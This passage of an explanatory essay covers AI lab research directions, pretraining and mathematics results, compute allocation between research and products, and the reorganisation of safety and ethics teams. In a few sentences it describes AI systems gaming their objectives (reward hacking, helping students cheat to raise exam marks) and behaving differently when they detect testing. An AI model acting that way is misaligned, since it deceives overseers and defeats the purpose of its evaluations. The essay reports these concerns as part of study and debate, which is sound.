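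Google had two AI laboratories with different research traditions. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, was best known for reinforcement learning in games, though it also built the language models Gopher and Chinchilla. Google Brain worked on neural networks more broadly, and its researchers helped invent the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Google merged the laboratories in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and their combined staff developed the Gemini language models.

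David Silver was a leading representative of the reinforcement-learning tradition. He led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which learned first from records of human games and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without human games. It started with only the rules, trained by playing against itself, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.

Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalised from this in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argued that a system that learns mainly from human data will struggle to discover what no human knows. They wanted future systems to act over long periods and learn from the measurable results of their actions, such as a student's exam marks or the strength of a new material. The usual objection is that Go has exact rules and an undisputed winner, while most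 human goals are harder to measure. For example, a system that maximises exam marks might learn to help students cheat.

In 2024 DeepMind combined the two traditions in AlphaProof, which Silver helped to lead. It began with a language model and improved by searching for proofs that a computer could check. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver nevertheless left, as Fortune reported in January 2026, and founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from their own experience. Nothing public suggests a quarrel like Tworek's, so Silver more likely left to pursue the work he wanted to do than because he had lost a dispute inside Google.

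### Sutskever's "age of research"

Sutskever had been a leading advocate of scale, so people noticed when he seemed to change his mind. He had left OpenAI after his part in the 2023 boardroom crisis and founded Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said the age of research had now returned, with much bigger computers.

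Sutskever complained that models do very well on tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model may fix one programming error by introducing another, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second. He did not say that scaling had stopped working, but he thought people generalise much better from much less practice, and that making everything 100 times larger would not close that gap. He had an interest in this being true, because his company could not afford as many chips as OpenAI or Google.

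His description of the recent past seemed reasonable at the time. The May 2025 post *What's going on with AI progress and trends* had already described conditions in which pretraining scaling "appears to no longer work".

### OpenAI's pretraining record

A year later, OpenAI published figures that partly supported this view of the past but made it a poor guide to 2026. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5 and measure how well each predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Researchers at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analysed them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The probability given to the correct next token was therefore rising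 by about 17% a year, up from about 2%. (These losses are for code, so they are not comparable with those in the Chinchilla table.)

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, noted that perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in the earlier part of the record, although nearly three years separate the models. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example in which GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

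Other measures also show the effect of reasoning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three of four measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a programming test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, which recent reinforcement learning had not focused on. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress on a broad capability index roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The lag may simply mean that Anthropic started large-scale reinforcement learning later.

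The sharp improvement in 2026 has several possible explanations. The LessWrong user gw suggested in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused compute at once. If so, the seven-fold acceleration is largely OpenAI catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected the curve's shape came from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubted this but could not rule it out because the sample of code was small.

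Better methods may also account for much of the fall. If compute grows at a steady rate, standard scaling laws predict that loss will fall more and more slowly, not seven times faster. OpenAI did not publish the compute behind each model, and Raschka wanted to see the same chart with compute on the horizontal axis. Even that chart would not fully separate the effects of method and scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements in method helped more at larger scales, so a lab may need a huge training run to benefit from a new idea.

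Patel and Han tried to separate the effects of data and model design by training small models with combinations of the public data and training methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model design made it 3.7 times more efficient. This counts against the view that the next advance will come from a new architecture. But they also warned that careful data selection matters more for small models, and that new designs may have contributed mainly by making very large training runs possible.

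A lower loss also does not translate directly into ability. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, stressed that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The next day, METR researchers offered a hypothesis for why OpenAI's loss broke its trend while two broad capability indexes did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they think models differ in how well they use several output tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas many capability tests let a model reason at length.

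In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it is plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, progress could continue even if the pretraining curve flattened again.

### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics has been the hardest evidence for sceptics to explain. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), in the newsletter Understanding AI, reported that he had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community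 certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, also with a version in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported this in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). He also relayed the view of Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, that the proof introduces a completely new construction.

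These successes were part of a wave of AI results in mathematics. During that wave, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the field were resolved within six months, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder. The post also examined whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a machine might do by trying many cases. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human mathematicians' results over the past decade.

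Systems built on language models can do more than repeat what people have written. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors also fails here, since a system could not write a proof of millions of lines if every mistake were permanent. But the results do not show that scale alone was enough. Models grew larger in the same period that brought better reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and teams of agents, and the proofs do not show how much each contributed. Mathematics is also close to the conditions in which Silver expected learning from experience to work, because a computer can check a proof with little computation and without human judgement.

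Models look less impressive on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks models could complete 80% of the time. The forecast lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and often lack a reliable checker. The gap fits Sutskever's complaint that models generalise poorly, but models may also just need more training of the current kind.

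LeCun, Tworek and Silver can now test their ideas with investors' money instead of having to ask an employer for chips. A system that learned a new job from a few weeks of experience, or controlled an unfamiliar robot after little practice, would be strong evidence for their ideas if language models could not do the same. Failure would be harder to interpret, because their companies have much less compute than OpenAI or Google and a good idea can fail when the experiment is too small.

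## Research units and product divisions competing for compute

Researchers at a large lab have to request chips, and they compete for them with the teams that run its products. A chip that is serving customers cannot run an experiment at the same time. Scheduling can ease the conflict. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, wrote in 2025 that it shifted chips to research at night, when fewer people used its chatbot. But a training run that lasts for months needs its chips around the clock.

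Inside a lab, compute works much like money. Leaders can divide it as finely as they like, and almost every team could use more. Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, told Fortune (2025) how much she liked OpenAI president Greg Brockman's clear view of compute as a currency. Compute is also harder to get than money, because an investor can transfer a billion dollars in a day but a data centre takes much longer to build. According to resource-dependence theory, the people who allocate chips should therefore be powerful.

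### How OpenAI divides its chips

In a 2025 interview reported by Business Insider, Brockman described how OpenAI allocated compute. Altman and Fidji Simo, who ran the company's products, split it between research and products. Pachocki and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, then divided the research share, and a small team reassigned chips as projects finished. He said deciding who gets chips was "pain and suffering" because people kept bringing excellent new ideas.

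Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), an interview with Chen, reports 300 research projects in OpenAI's lab of about 500 people, so most of the projects must be small. In 2024 OpenAI reviewed its compute budget every quarter, according to Fortune (2024).

The method of dividing the chips matters as much as the total. Suppose a company has 1,000 units of compute and gives 400 to its products. Research teams have asked for 750 of the remaining 600. Leaders could cut every request by a fifth, or they could fill the requests in order of rank until the chips run out. (All these numbers are invented.)

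| Project, in order of rank | Request | Equal cuts | By rank | By rank, after products take 50 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next flagship model | 400 | 320 | 400 | 400 |
| Reasoning experiments | 150 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Alignment research | 100 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| New architecture | 100 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

An experiment that is too small may produce no answer, so equal cuts could waste every team's share even though they look fair. Ranking projects avoids this by putting all the risk on those at the bottom. In the last column, research still has 55% of the company's compute, but the alignment team has lost all of its share.

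OpenAI's leaders have not publicly described a formal way to appeal compute decisions. A team that loses can wait for the next review or go back to the executives who refused it. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote about such arguments in a 2023 email. AI Engineering's *OpenAI's Internal Power Struggle* summarizes his account: the product side needed chips for ChatGPT and for businesses that built on OpenAI's models, while researchers could use an almost unlimited number. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's chips, so Scott was well placed to hear which side wanted more.

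Executives also lack compute for their own plans. In 2026 Brockman said that OpenAI had only two top priorities, a personal assistant and an agent for difficult work, and lacked the compute to support both at once, according to Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* In an earlier video, described in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy*, he said that demand for products such as image generation made it hard to launch features and invest in research. Brockman had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was also justifying huge spending on data centres, but few executives say openly that their products are holding back their research.

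### What OpenAI's spending shows

The best public breakdown is for 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated it from press reports of OpenAI's total spending and its own calculations of what each released model cost to train. Aigazine lists the results:

| Use of compute, 2024 | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Basic research, experiments and unreleased models | $4.5 billion |
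| Final training run of GPT-4.5 | $400 million |
| Final training runs of other models | $80 million |
| Serving users | $2 billion |

On these figures, research and development received about 70% of the compute. Epoch AI pointed out in a 2026 follow-up that the final training runs used only about a tenth of that share. The figure for serving users excludes Microsoft's own infrastructure, and the top category includes both tests for the next commercial model and ideas that may never become a product.

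OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. This total does not show whether research has kept its share.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported complaints from current and former employees that ChatGPT was crowding out long-term research. Researchers had to apply to senior executives for compute, and those who weren't working on language models often got none or too little to test their ideas. Staff who worked on image and video generation also felt neglected. The same report described Tworek's failed request. Chen replied that foundational research still received most of the compute. This is consistent with Epoch AI's figures for 2024, but the lowest-ranked projects could still have received none, as in the invented example.

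### The promise to Superalignment

A team that expects to rank low in priority for compute might ask for a guaranteed share. OpenAI promised one in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would give the team 20% of the compute it had secured by that month, over the next four years.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured to date. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that the team never received this share and got far less through the ordinary quarterly budget. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, publicly supported part of their account when he resigned in May 2024, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI dissolved the team the same month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded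 to Leike's criticism by agreeing that the company had a lot more to do on safety.

The promise was also vague. One of Fortune's sources said there had never been clear metrics for it. It could have meant a fifth of the 2023 chips for each of the four years, or a fifth of one year's use spread over all four. Even under the more generous reading, the team's share would shrink as OpenAI grew. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and tripled its compute every year, a fixed reserve of 20 units would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. The reserve would have taken the largest share of OpenAI's compute at the beginning, when the team was asking for it.

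A better promise would have named a percentage of current compute, a date and someone outside the research leadership to check it. Without these, the team depended on the goodwill of executives who had other requests to fill.

### Meta's research laboratory and its successors

Meta separated research from products and then reversed course. FAIR, the research lab Yann LeCun founded, had considerable academic freedom from the start. In February 2023 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, created a separate product group for generative AI. The Information reported later that year that the researchers behind the first Llama model had fought with another FAIR team over compute, and that many had left. FAIR also had conflicts with the product group over chips.

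Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, announced on 1 April 2025 that she was leaving. Four days later the product group released Llama 4, which disappointed many developers. Meta had also entered a version tuned for conversation, different from the one it released, in a popular public ranking. The company denied training its models on test questions. LeCun, who had left Meta by January 2026 and had little reason to soften his criticism of the product group, told the Financial Times that month that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved.

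Zuckerberg responded by creating Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang. Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Wang's company, Scale AI. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the two men's account of how the unit began. They also recalled the chief financial officer's warning that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

By August 2025 Meta's new organisation had four parts. TBD Lab trained the largest models, FAIR continued with research, and two other groups handled products and infrastructure. Wang wrote that FAIR's ideas would feed into TBD Lab's training runs, which made FAIR partly a supplier to another team. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the three groups other than TBD Lab. FAIR lost jobs even though the product group had built Llama 4. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

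The new unit soon clashed with the product side too. The New York Times reported in December 2025 that two senior executives wanted its work to improve Facebook and Instagram's feeds and advertising, while Wang wanted to catch up with OpenAI and Google first. The advertising business also competes seriously for chips. Epoch AI guesses that Meta Superintelligence Labs uses about half of Meta's compute, and lists recommender systems, which choose what people see in their feeds, among the other large uses.

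Meta reorganised again in 2026, laying off 8,000 people and moving 7,000 to AI teams, according to Guardian Liberty Voice's *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* that the 6,500-person unit was in open revolt by June. Meta had drafted highly skilled engineers to label data. The chief technology officer called the reorganisation "atrocious", which is stronger evidence than anonymous complaints because he helped run the company.

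Meta's reorganizations did lead to the launch of an assistant and a family of models called Muse. Andrew Tulloch, a senior researcher who had rejoined the company in October 2025, waited until the launch had succeeded before leaving (Albergotti, 2026, *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). One departure does not show that the new structure has failed. But in three years Meta has tried a separate product group, a superintelligence unit and a mass transfer of engineers, and a five-year research project would have had to continue through all of these changes.

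### Google's merger and Alibaba's reorganisation

Before Google merged them in 2023, Brain and DeepMind built competing language models with separate compute. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, later recalled writing in a one-page memo that this was a stupid way to divide the company's chips, people and ideas. After the merger, Hassabis led the combined laboratory and Dean became chief scientist. In 2024 Google moved model-building teams from its research division into Google DeepMind, and later the team that makes the Gemini app.

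Combining the laboratories saved Google from paying for the same work twice, but the duplication had some value. In the spring of 2022, DeepMind published the Chinchilla results, which favoured smaller models trained on more data, while Brain presented PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters. Two independent teams could test different ideas at full scale, whereas a single team has to choose between them earlier.

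The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that work on Gemini took priority in Google DeepMind's internal competition for data and compute, according to people who had worked there. Other research has continued, including AlphaProof, which reached its medal standard after the merger. Epoch AI guesses that Google DeepMind uses about half of Google's compute, with outside cloud customers among the main competitors for the rest.

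Lin Junyang resigned in early March 2026 as technical lead of Qwen, Alibaba's family of widely used open-weight models. Chinese media linked his departure to a plan to split his team into separate groups for different stages of model development. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, confirmed the resignation and promised more resources for the company's main models. The timing suggests that the reorganisation contributed to Lin's decision, but he did not publicly explain it in detail.

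### Independence or integration

Supporters of independent laboratories argue that good research often takes a long time to produce results. A product manager can usually show what more compute would do for customers next month, while a researcher with a new architecture can offer only a chance of something better in several years. If both have to justify themselves every quarter, the researcher will usually lose, even when the research is worth more on average.

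Integration also has advantages for researchers. Products bring in money for chips and supply data that a laboratory could not collect by itself. They also let researchers test whether an idea works outside a paper. The inventors of the transformer, for example, worked at Google and tested their design on translation, which Google needed for a product used by millions.

Nicholas Argyres and Brian Silverman tested part of this argument in a 2004 study of 71 large companies that did a lot of research. They compared companies that controlled research centrally with those that left it to their divisions, and used later patents to measure how far each invention had spread. Inventions from companies with centralised research influenced later technology more, and across a wider range of fields. This fits the case for protection, but companies choose their own structure, and those with more ambitious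 research may be more likely to centralise it. An invention can also influence many later patents without earning its owner anything.

Xerox is the usual example of this problem. Its Palo Alto laboratory, PARC, had enough independence to develop the laser printer and much of the modern personal computer in the 1970s, but that independence did not help Xerox recognise their value. Xerox made a great deal of money from the printer, which was close to its copier business, and very little from the computer. Henry Chesbrough studied 35 ventures that left Xerox with its technology, and found that the ones that reached the stock market eventually became worth more than Xerox. He thought managers had judged the projects by how well they suited the copier business.

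AT&T's telephone monopoly provided reliable funding for its research arm, Bell Labs, so researchers could wait years for a result. They also knew what the telephone network needed, including a replacement for unreliable vacuum tubes, and in 1947 they invented the transistor. No frontier lab has a monopoly like AT&T's, which makes this arrangement difficult to copy.

OpenAI already divides its compute centrally, so the 2004 study does not suggest an obvious reform. Central allocation protects long-term work only if leaders are willing to refuse a product that customers want now.

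### Anthropic moves researchers to safety work

Most of these transfers favoured products or the next large model, but Anthropic moved staff in the other direction twice in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a drive that began in April sent about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also moved temporarily from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

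The second transfer has no planned end. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that Amodei announced the move of more than 100 others on 30 November. They come mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (the work of running finished models), and include several senior leaders. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's staff but would be a larger proportion of the teams that build its models.

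Amodei also postponed the next model's pretraining from November to January, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security. In the essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

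A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might just have finished a round of pretraining and planned to use the chips for post-training anyway. Someone replied that an employee would probably blow the whistle if the pause were only a cover. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, including moving so many researchers. Amodei gave figures for people but not for compute, and researchers who move to alignment may not achieve much there without chips. Investors did not seem to expect a large loss, since Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement.

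Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before he quit, is a more useful source because he praised the transfer while criticising the company. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) counted it among Anthropic's "meaningful unilateral sacrifices". But he thought the company had sped up the AI race overall, and its reluctance to risk falling behind had disturbed him. The people it has moved know how to make models more capable, and their old teams will want them back if a competitor pulls ahead.

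## Responsible-AI ethics teams and long-term alignment teams

Responsible-AI teams study present harms. Their staff tend to have different training from alignment staff, and the two groups disagree about which danger is most urgent. In 2026, Anthropic moved researchers mostly to alignment, monitoring and security. Google, Microsoft and Meta had earlier made very different decisions about their responsible-AI teams.

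### Two research traditions

Responsible-AI staff usually start with the people a system affects. They might check whether a face-analysis program works as well for Black women as for white men. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace this work to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

Long-term alignment staff start by asking what happens if a very capable system has a slightly wrong objective. Their tradition began with writers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who feared that machines more intelligent than people could destroy humanity. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which Dario Amodei co-wrote, turned such fears into research problems such as reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

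| | Responsible-AI teams | Long-term alignment teams |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Bias, privacy, misinformation, labour conditions | Deception, loss of human control, catastrophe |
| Usual diagnosis | The system repeats existing inequalities | The system pursues the wrong objective |
| Methods | Audits by demographic group, documentation, consulting affected people | Provoking dangerous behaviour in tests, studying a model's internal workings |
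| Usual place | Research, policy or product divisions | Research, close to model training |
| Signs of success | Smaller gaps between groups, changes to products | Fewer dangerous actions, methods that still work on stronger models |

Suppose a company tests a new filter on 1,000 harmless messages, 900 in standard English and 100 in a dialect, and the filter wrongly blocks 18 of the first group and 12 of the second. The overall error rate is 3%, but the rate is 2% for standard English and 12% for the dialect. A responsible-AI researcher would want to close that gap. An alignment researcher might worry more that the company's model behaves differently when it can tell that someone is testing it, which these error rates don't measure.

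The two teams' work overlaps a good deal. Both test for misuse by trying to make a model produce harmful output, such as racist abuse or instructions for a weapon. Both also care about training on human ratings, but alignment staff ask whether ratings will still work once a model knows more than its raters, while responsible-AI staff ask who the raters are, what they earn and whose values they bring. In 2019 Google's Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and seven co-authors proposed Model Cards, short documents that record where a model works well and where it fails. OpenAI credited the idea in its 2023 system card for GPT-4, which also covered severe risks.

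The teams compete for jobs, executives' time and influence over launches. Alignment staff who work on severe risks have an advantage in influencing launches. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, sets thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons but not for bias, so a researcher who finds that a model treats two groups unequally has to persuade someone to delay the launch.

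### How far apart the researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation in published research. They used keywords to find safety and ethics papers among 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. Only 609 of these, or 9.5%, contained keywords from both fields, and 83.1% of collaborations on papers were between researchers in the same camp.

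The 83.1% figure probably overstates the gap between safety and ethics research, because it seems to leave out "mixed" authors, whose work contained keywords from both fields. They made up 51% of authors with at least two papers. The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stayed inside their own field. For every 100 collaborations between the fields, these percentages imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That puts 491 of 591 collaborations, or 83.1%, inside a single field, which matches the reported figure without counting any mixed authors.

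Roytburg and Miller found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88%. (The abstract gives the 5% as a share of papers, but the detailed results are for authors.) When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figures were still 53% and 86%. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few prolific people connect almost any research field.

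Stronger evidence of a divide is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics author pairs were within five co-authorship steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. The difference is real but modest, and it describes conference authors in general, who may never have worked at a frontier lab.

### How ethics staff get product teams to act

Responsible-AI staff inside companies depend heavily on persuasion. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), most of whom had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly to ethics staff but often did nothing. Product managers, who controlled the time and money, resisted anything that might delay a launch. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff could rarely prove that a fault would cost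 more than fixing it. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

Some learned to work around this. A researcher whom Ali and colleagues call Kate very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told teams she was there to help them make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team so that the right people would be in the room when he presented his results. Others built automated tests that took engineers little time. They had more success when product teams consulted them early, because plans could still change. A few companies required an impact assessment at the start of a project and a committee's approval for sensitive uses, and the interviewees who described these requirements mostly liked them.

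The sample is small, and many of the 150 or more people contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. The interviews may also understate how isolated these teams were. Ali and colleagues separately asked ten product managers at large technology companies about such teams. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their own company. Persuasion also leaves few formal rules behind, so if a manager closes the team, most of its influence ends.

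### Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

Gebru and Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people in the Google Brain laboratory. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) describes the team as good at persuasion. After one member had a quiet chat with an engineer, Gmail's suggested replies stopped defaulting to "he" for engineers. The team also helped persuade Google to limit a face-recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media companies, although competitors sold less restricted versions.

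In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other responsible-AI teams attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's. That month she began a paper with the linguist Emily Bender, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which reviewed known problems with these models, including the energy needed to train them and the difficulty of identifying the biases in a huge collection of text.

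In November Megan Kacholia, a Google executive, told Gebru to retract the paper or remove the Google employees' names. Gebru offered to take her own name off if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and made future reviews more transparent. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was stable. She also emailed a list for women at Google Brain, telling them to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference. Google rejected her conditions and ended her employment immediately, citing parts of that email. It called her departure a resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her.

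Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Timnit Gebru's email and the reply from Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research. Dean wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared their paper one day before the deadline, although Google required two weeks, and that it omitted recent work on efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru wrote that she had told the public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it and had sent it to more than 30 researchers. Both accounts of the timing could be accurate. But authors can usually add missing citations in a revision, and the conference's reviewers accepted the paper, so Dean's criticisms don't adequately explain why Google wanted it withdrawn.

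Mitchell then used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. Google dismissed her on 19 February 2021 and, in a statement, accused her of removing confidential documents and other employees' private data (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell wrote that the company was increasingly punishing the team for the trauma Gebru's dismissal had caused (Bloomberg News, *Google fires researcher Meg Mitchell, escalating AI saga*, 2021). By then Google had put its responsible-AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak (Grant and Bass, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, 2021).

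One explanation is that Google wanted to protect a valuable technology. An employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it came to search and advertising. Others suspected that responsible-AI groups with closer ties to products thought Gebru's team was intruding on their work. Gebru had also repeatedly challenged executives over the treatment of women and Black employees, which probably made them less willing to negotiate. None of these explanations involves long-term alignment researchers.

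### Closures at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 engineers, designers and philosophers in 2020. They helped product teams apply the company's principles, partly through a role-playing game about possible harms. In October 2022 a reorganisation cut the team to about seven people. John Montgomery, a vice president, told them that the chief executive and the chief technology officer wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes him from a recording of the meeting, which is unusually good evidence of a motive.

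An employee asked Montgomery to reconsider, and he refused. He said the team was "evolving" and that more of the work would move to product teams. On 6 March 2023, Microsoft eliminated what remained of the team.

Before Microsoft closed the team, it had warned in a memo that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles, and had suggested blocking their names in prompts. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while the company said it had changed the tool before launch in response to the memo. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI overall. If so, the closure moved responsible-AI work closer to product managers, whose releases that work could delay.

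Meta closed its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people in 2022 (Taylor, 2022, *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*). In its response to the UK's November 2023 AI Safety Summit, Meta said it was still investing in a separate Responsible AI team. That same month Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Meta was breaking up this team and moving most of its members to generative AI. According to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, others went to AI infrastructure, and Meta had laid off some of the team earlier that year.

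### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has mostly divided its safety work by how severe the harm could be. Its system card for GPT-5, for example, reports results on bias alongside tests for biological and cyber risks. Some of its specialist teams have not lasted long. In September 2024, a few months after dissolving Superalignment, OpenAI created a mission alignment team to promote its stated aim of benefiting all humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the team's seven members had moved elsewhere.

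In July 2026, OpenAI's head of safety was reportedly leaving, and one executive was to run both research and safety (Jackson Chen, *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, 2026). This could bring safety staff closer to the people who train the models, but an executive who is also responsible for research results may find it harder to argue for a delay. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and split the work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to an update to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

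In April 2024, Google transferred its responsible-AI researchers to Google DeepMind, which also has an alignment group, to bring them closer to the people building the models. In August 2026, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind for the division that handles public policy and lobbying. Some employees feared that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also raises a concern about the team's access.

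### Rivalry or cuts from above

Pressure to develop and sell generative AI explains companies' decisions to reorganize their ethics and alignment teams better than rivalry between the two traditions does. If alignment teams had won a contest for resources, posts should have moved to them from ethics teams. In the cases with known destinations, they mostly did not. Meta sent its responsible-AI staff to generative AI and infrastructure, and Montgomery wanted Microsoft's ethics work inside product teams. OpenAI also broke up its best-known long-term alignment team.

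Anthropic's transfers in 2026 are an exception to the general pattern, but they came mainly from teams that train and run models, so they were not a victory over ethics staff either. Rivalry may matter more in smaller decisions, such as which tests a company has time to run before a launch. A long-term safety programme might also make it easier for executives to close an ethics team without seeming careless, although no public document from these cases shows this.

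### Does long-term risk distract from present harm?

Many ethics researchers argue that talk of human extinction takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, often members of marginalised groups. Some add that technology companies benefit from discussing a hypothetical superintelligence instead of their current products. In 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

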